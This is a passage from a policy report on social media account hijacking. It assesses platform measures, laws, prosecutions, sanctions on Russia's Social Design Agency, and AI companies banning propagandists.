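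On Bluesky, owners couldn't start recovering their accounts until they noticed they were locked out, and they could then find the process confusing. The Star quotes the reporter Pamela Wood as saying that Bluesky "didn't provide much information". Arab News reports that Jake Tucker, editorial director of the PC Gaming Show, wrote of getting a suspended account back "somehow".

Bluesky does not seem to have published how long removals or recoveries took. The posts' low view counts are weak evidence that the response was fast, because a dormant account may draw few views however long a post stays up.

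### Suspending accounts and holding posts

Suspending an account stops the hijacker at once, even if nobody can reach the owner. Speed matters because posts draw many of their views early. Suspension does little harm when the account is dormant, but a journalist may lose an important channel during a major story. A news agency also cannot use a suspended account to correct a false report the hijacker posted. The platform could reduce this harm by blocking new posts and displaying a notice that the account may have been hijacked.

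Another option is to hold an unusual post until the owner confirms it. Judging roughly by COMPA's false alarms, this would have delayed none of AP's 100 legitimate tweets, 47 of the Guardian's, and one in 25 from ordinary users. Holding posts therefore makes most sense for prominent accounts with regular habits, and a newsroom wanting this protection could require its staff to use a single publishing tool.

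The confirmation request has to go to a device the owner registered before the suspicious login, since a hijacker may already have changed the email address. A newsroom could ask a second editor to approve the post. Posts about real emergencies would not necessarily be delayed, because COMPA checks how someone posts rather than how shocking the news is, but a reporter who had to borrow a phone during an attack would still have to wait. No platform appears to have published a trial of this measure.

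### Badges and signed content

Badges mainly address impersonation. In late November 2024, Indicator's *44 of the top 100 bluesky accounts have a duplicate* found lookalikes of many of the network's most popular users. At one point, 20 accounts impersonated Kamala Harris, who had no Bluesky account. ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots* reported that about two-thirds of the lookalikes were gone two weeks later. A badge would have helped readers tell the remaining ones from the originals.

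A verification badge does not help after a takeover, because the hijacker gets it with the account, and it may make false posts more believable. A platform could hide the badge whenever someone logs in from a new device or changes the recovery details, and restore it once the owner confirms the change. This would inconvenience owners who had just bought a new phone, and there seems to be no evidence on whether readers would notice the missing badge.

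Signed content could help in some cases. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera maker or publisher attach a signed record to a photograph, video or audio file. The signature works like the one a passkey produces, except that anyone can check it. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its content is true.

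A hijacker who has only a newsroom's social media password cannot sign a new video in its name. If the hijacker also gets the signing key, or gets into a system that signs everything automatically, the signature would make the fake more credible. A hijacker could also put a false caption on an old video with a genuine signature. Signatures on images and video would not have helped against the false AP report, which was a line of text.

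Readers also have to expect a signature before its absence can warn them. As long as most genuine posts have none, an unsigned video is not suspicious. There appears to be no field study of whether signatures make people less likely to believe posts from hijacked accounts.

### Corrections and second sources

An organisation that has lost its account needs another way to reach people. The Nigerian Army published its warning on Facebook and told the public to rely on its other official channels. *Nigerian Army Regains Control Of X Account 2 Months After Hacking Attempt* (David, 2026) quotes the army's spokesperson thanking the public and the media for relying on those channels while it could not access the account.

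The AP and Qatar cases suggest that a correction through another channel can work within minutes, but only if the audience is willing to believe it.

A backup channel is useful only if the hijacker cannot take it over too, so it needs its own login and recovery address. Another account run by the same institution may not be safe enough. Nigeria's Defence Headquarters, for example, had reported a breach of its own X account two weeks before the attack on the army's account. Readers also need to know about the channel in advance, because a hijacker could otherwise announce a fake one. An organisation can list its official channels on its website and ask newsrooms to save a telephone number for checking urgent reports.

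News organisations and traders can protect themselves by waiting for a second, independent source. In Qatar, the hackers controlled both the state news agency's website and its Twitter account, so each seemed to confirm the other. Ten newspapers that quote the same hijacked post count as one source. In the SEC case, a trader could have checked whether the agency had published the approval on its own website.

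A trader who waited three minutes would have avoided selling on the false AP report. But a trader who waits three minutes after a true report of an attack will probably sell at a lower price than everyone who acted at once. Each firm therefore has a reason to trade immediately, even if the market would be calmer when everyone waits. A rule for automated systems would also have had a limited effect in 2013 if, as Eric Hunsader concluded, people made the first trades.

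## Laws, prosecutions and sanctions

Platforms and phone companies may do too little to prevent account hijacking because other people bear much of the harm. Governments can change this by imposing duties on the companies, and they can also punish the attackers. They have tried both but have rarely measured the results.

### Duties on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, and take steps to reduce them. They must consider deliberate manipulation through fake or automated accounts, but the Act does not require passkeys or set a deadline for returning a stolen account. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

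These rules did not cover Bluesky when hijackers used it for Russian propaganda, because it had only about 42 million users worldwide.

There is little sign that the DSA has kept state propaganda off the platforms it does cover. In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) compared Facebook advertisements with leaked files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company that researchers blame for the Bluesky takeovers. Meta sometimes approved an advertisement on the same day the agency's artists drew the cartoon in it. Advertisers must name who benefits from an advertisement, but Meta accepted answers such as "0" and "Fake". In November 2024, CeMAS found that X was still responding inconsistently to the same operation, although the Commission had already opened a case against X.

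*Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), an evidence review for a NATO-accredited research centre, cites experiments in which platforms still failed to find and remove inauthentic content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Colley found hardly any other research on whether such regulation works.

Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta over deceptive advertising and disinformation in April 2024, according to Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024), and does not appear to have issued a final decision on those issues. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the check marks X sells could mislead users, but that decision does not help people whose accounts are stolen.

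The DSA has made propaganda easier to study. Bouchaud and colleagues had about 500 of the agency's advertisements from before Meta expanded its public advertising library to comply with the Act, and more than 8,000 from the 14 months afterwards.

Breach-notification laws also produce information about takeovers. Meta's filings under US state laws revealed when the 2026 Instagram takeovers began and how many people they affected. But these laws protect people whose personal data a company has exposed, so they don't require anyone to warn followers who read a hijacker's posts. They also work poorly when hijackers use passwords leaked from another company, as Bluesky believed had happened to its users.

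After the 2020 Twitter hack, New York's financial regulator proposed that the largest social media companies have their own security regulator, as big banks do. The Regulatory Review's *Social Media's Cybersecurity Shortcomings* says this body would run stress tests with mock cyberattacks and election interference. In a report quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity lessons from the Twitter hack*, the New York regulator complained of a "regulatory vacuum" because the laws that applied to Twitter covered personal data and not the security of the service as a whole. As of December 2026, the United States does not appear to have created such a regulator.

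The regulator's best evidence was that cryptocurrency companies under its supervision had blocked $1.5 million in payments to the hackers, according to BloombergQuint's *New York Calls for Social Media Oversight After Twitter Hack*. But the regulator was assessing its own work, and the companies could easily block the payments once the hackers had posted their bitcoin addresses to millions of people.

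### The attorneys general's letter to Meta

In March 2024, 41 attorneys general from US states and the District of Columbia asked Meta to deal with account takeovers on Facebook and Instagram. Their letter, NAAG's *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), states that New York's office received 73 complaints in 2019, 783 in 2023, and 128 in January 2024, about twice the monthly average for 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, complaints rose by 740% in Vermont, 330% in North Carolina, 270% in Pennsylvania and 256% in Illinois.

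The letter gives no totals for those four states, and in a state as small as Vermont, a 740% increase could mean a rise from five complaints to 42. People may also have complained more because they learned that an attorney general might help. The attorneys general noted that the increase began around the time Meta announced about 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, but said they could not be certain of a connection.

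They asked Meta to spend more on preventing takeovers and helping victims, and wrote that they refused "to operate as the customer service representatives of your company." They also asked how many takeovers had occurred in the past five years and how many staff worked on the problem. Meta told reporters that scammers use every platform and keep adapting, and that it invests heavily in reviewers and in tools for detecting compromised accounts. Meta does not appear to have published the requested figures.

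The letter had no legal force, and there is no evidence that it reduced takeovers. Faster help can also create new risks, as the 2026 Instagram takeovers showed.

### Phone companies and SIM swaps

The FCC (2023), which regulates US phone companies, adopted rules requiring mobile providers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number to a new SIM card or company. Providers must also notify the customer immediately when someone requests such a change.

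Much of this is apparently still not compulsory. In its notice, the FCC set January 2024 as the general start date but delayed several central provisions "indefinitely", until the White House budget office had reviewed the information companies would have to collect. Companies had until 8 July 2024 to comply with the rest. Trade associations asked for more time, and American Legal Blogger's *FCC grants partial waiver of SIM swap port out fraud compliance deadlines* (2024) reports that the FCC agreed in part. As of December 2026, the FCC appears not to have issued a later notice setting a start date for the delayed provisions.

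Nobody can yet say whether the rules reduce SIM swaps. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, asked the FCC not to delay the rules and to make providers report fraud. Those reports would have supplied some of the data needed to judge the rules' effect. In the SEC case, an immediate notice could have exposed the SIM swap before the false post appeared, but only if it had been sent somewhere other than the phone number the criminals were taking over.

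### Official accounts and accounts that move markets

Since 2022, US federal policy has required government staff to use phishing-resistant logins for their agencies' own systems. Social media accounts run on outside companies' systems, however, and the SEC's staff were able to have two-factor authentication switched off on its account for about six months. After the account was hacked, Senators Ron Wyden and Cynthia Lummis asked the SEC's inspector general to investigate, arguing that the agency should have protected its accounts with security keys.

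No financial regulator appears to require a strong login for social media accounts that can move markets. In April 2013, three weeks before the false AP report, the SEC said that companies could make important announcements on social media if they had told investors which accounts to follow. Its guidance aimed to give all investors the news at the same time and set no security standard for the accounts. Since late 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, which is far too late to stop anyone from trading on a false post.

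Requiring security keys for the official accounts of listed companies and government agencies would cost little. It would probably have stopped the people who hijacked the SEC's X account, unless they could have bypassed the key through X's recovery process. The same requirement for news organisations would be harder to justify, because a government could use security inspections to harass a newsroom that criticises it.

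### Prosecutions

Computer intrusion laws make it a crime to take over someone's account, with or without AI. The time between the crime and the sentence has varied widely.

| Hijacking | Person sentenced | Prison sentence | Time from attack to sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2013 | Ahmad Umar Agha | 42 months | 13 years 6 months |
| Twitter, 2020 | Main attacker, aged 17 | 3 years | 8 months |
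| Twitter, 2020 | Joseph O'Connor | 5 years | 2 years 11 months |
| SEC, 2024 | The man who swapped the SIM | 14 months | 1 year 4 months |

The difference was mostly due to where the attackers lived. Agha was out of reach in Syria for years, while the main Twitter attacker lived in Florida.

Prosecution is therefore more likely to discourage a teenager in Florida than a hacker whose own government protects him. Even that is uncertain, because criminals still promote cryptocurrency from stolen accounts and nobody knows how many others decided against it. There appears to be no public record of charges over the Bluesky or Instagram takeovers of 2026.

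### Sanctions on the Social Design Agency

Governments use sanctions against people they cannot arrest. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency in July 2023, followed by the United States in March 2024 and Britain in October 2024. Such sanctions freeze assets, ban travel and forbid companies from doing business with those listed.

On 11 May 2026, Britain added 49 of the agency's workers, including writers, translators and video makers, to its sanctions list, according to the UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions*. Britain accused the agency of planning to influence Armenian politics but did not mention Bluesky in the announcement, although hijackers were posting about Armenia there that month. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 16 November the EU sanctioned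 24 employees, 22 of whom were already on Britain's list. The EU also listed the agency again under different rules, which would allow a ban on transactions involving servers and network equipment.

A translator in Moscow with no money abroad may lose little from an asset freeze. Sanctions on junior staff could still make the work less attractive to people who hope to travel or work in Europe, but no public data show whether the agency has had trouble hiring.

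### Did the agency's output fall?

The best test uses the agency's advertising on Facebook. Bouchaud and colleagues could see how many accounts each advertisement reached in the EU, but not what it cost, so they applied the average price from leaked records of 2022:

*estimated spending = accounts reached ÷ 1,000 × $3.22*

Their estimates cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of the table shows the monthly average for each. The figures for 2022 and early 2023 come from other sources.

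| Period | Estimated spending | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2022 | $105,000 | $26,000 |
| January to July 2023 | $19,546 | $2,800 |
| *EU sanctions, July 2023* | | |
| 17 August to September 2023 | $35,381 | $24,000 |
| October to December 2023 | $78,373 | $26,000 |
| January to March 2024 | $87,173 | $29,000 |
| *US sanctions, March 2024* | | |
| April to July 2024 | $129,689 | $32,000 |

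The jump after the EU's sanctions may not be real, because Meta's expanded library made advertisements much easier to find from August 2023. The later rows share a source and method, and they show spending rising by about a third in a year, including after the US sanctions. Better detection could explain some of the rise, but there is no sign of a fall.

The operation also kept posting on X after Britain's sanctions. Nazari (2024), in *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions*, counted 959 of its posts between 3 November and 4 December 2024. It published about 18 a day in the first week, almost none for two weeks, and then 62 a day in the last ten days. One month is too short to establish a trend.

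The agency's campaigns continued into 2026. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes its network of imitation news sites as continuously active since 2022. The Insider (2026) reported on the agency's campaigns before that year's elections in Hungary and Armenia. If Clemson University's attribution is right, the agency also began hijacking Bluesky accounts after the EU, the United States and Britain had sanctioned it.

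The sanctions did not stop the agency, and there is no evidence that they reduced its activity, though we cannot know whether it would have done more without them. The case also provides little evidence about sanctions that companies obey, because Meta kept selling advertisements to the agency. Colley cites a 2026 finding by EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation in Brussels, that the agency could still use hosting in the Netherlands and advertising services in Ireland.

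Sanctions did more when companies enforced them, but Miguel and colleagues call the usual result "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". After the EU banned the Russian broadcaster RT in March 2022, visits to its website from search engines fell by 100% and visits from social media by 70%, according to Colley. Total traffic fell by only 18%, and RT gradually got around the ban with copies of its website. Two propaganda sites stopped their regular work after Britain sanctioned them in December 2025, but by May 2026 Britain was sanctioning two replacements, according to the UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026).

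Advertising restrictions seem to have caused the agency more trouble than sanctions did, judging by its own records. In notes from a June 2024 meeting, staff complained that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, though they still saw "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed using pictures without links and material that was less political, including cats. Meta had apparently not banned political advertising in those countries, so staff may have been noticing better detection. It is unclear from the leaked files how the agency paid Meta despite the sanctions.

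Punishment can help a propaganda contractor. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents and concluded that the Social Design Agency had used countermeasures to strengthen its own position. A contractor can show its funders a sanctions notice as evidence of impact, just as the agency did with fact-checks. Governments could reduce this benefit if, when they announce sanctions, they also published how few people the campaign reached.

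### Laws against impersonation and cloned voices

US federal law has long made it a crime to pose as a federal official, which would cover whoever imitated Marco Rubio. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since April 2024 also allows penalties against people who pose as businesses or government bodies. The Commission proposed extending the rule to people who pose as private individuals, but does not appear to have done so.

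Laws on cloned voices are newer and narrower. In February 2024, weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls that cloned President Joe Biden's voice, the FCC ruled that existing limits on automated calls with artificial voices cover AI voices. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The ruling does not apply to voice messages sent on apps such as Signal, which the Rubio impostor used.

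The EU's AI Act requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, starting in August 2026 under the timetable adopted in 2024. Honest advertisers and film-makers may comply, but a hijacker who has already broken the law to take over an account will not.

Victims and prosecutors can use these laws once they have identified an impostor. There appear to be no studies of whether the laws reduce impersonation. The FBI's warnings about people posing as senior US officials came in 2025, after both the trade rule and the ruling on cloned voices, so neither was enough to stop such impersonation.

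Owners of well-known names can also reclaim lookalike web addresses through dispute procedures. Miguel and colleagues list successful cases by *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Le Monde* and the French foreign ministry, but they consider the registries that administer web addresses the most effective place to act against this kind of imitation. Each successful case removes only one address. *Le Parisien* recovered one in February 2024, and Nazari found that someone had registered another imitation of the newspaper that July.

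### Bans by AI companies

AI companies can act faster than courts because they can close an account without proving a crime or knowing the customer's real name. A ban interrupts the operation and can produce evidence for other investigators. But people can open new accounts, as one Iranian operation did after OpenAI banned it.

A more serious objection is that attackers can switch to open-weight models, which can be downloaded and which a company's ban does not affect. The Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns of 2026 used such models.

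Defenders of bans can reply that many attackers still use commercial models. Staff at Iranian state-aligned institutions used Claude for propaganda in 2026, although open-weight models were available, and the Social Design Agency's staff were discussing ChatGPT for memes and cartoons in June 2023. Commercial models may be better or easier to use, so losing access to them hinders attackers somewhat. But AI companies can see only the attackers who stayed, so nobody knows how many have left.

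The disadvantage of moving to an open-weight model also depends on the task. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, which may matter to someone trying to break into a well-defended account but matters much less to someone who wants 50 versions of a tweet. Governments could restrict future releases of open-weight models, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded, and restrictions would also affect researchers and businesses that use the models legitimately.

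A stronger reply is that an attacker needs more than a model. Leaked screenshots show that the Social Design Agency used at least 170 fake accounts to advertise on Facebook in Germany and Italy in 2022. An agent running on a private computer still needs accounts on someone else's platform, and often phone numbers, web addresses and hosting. The companies that supply these can refuse or remove a customer no matter which model wrote the posts.
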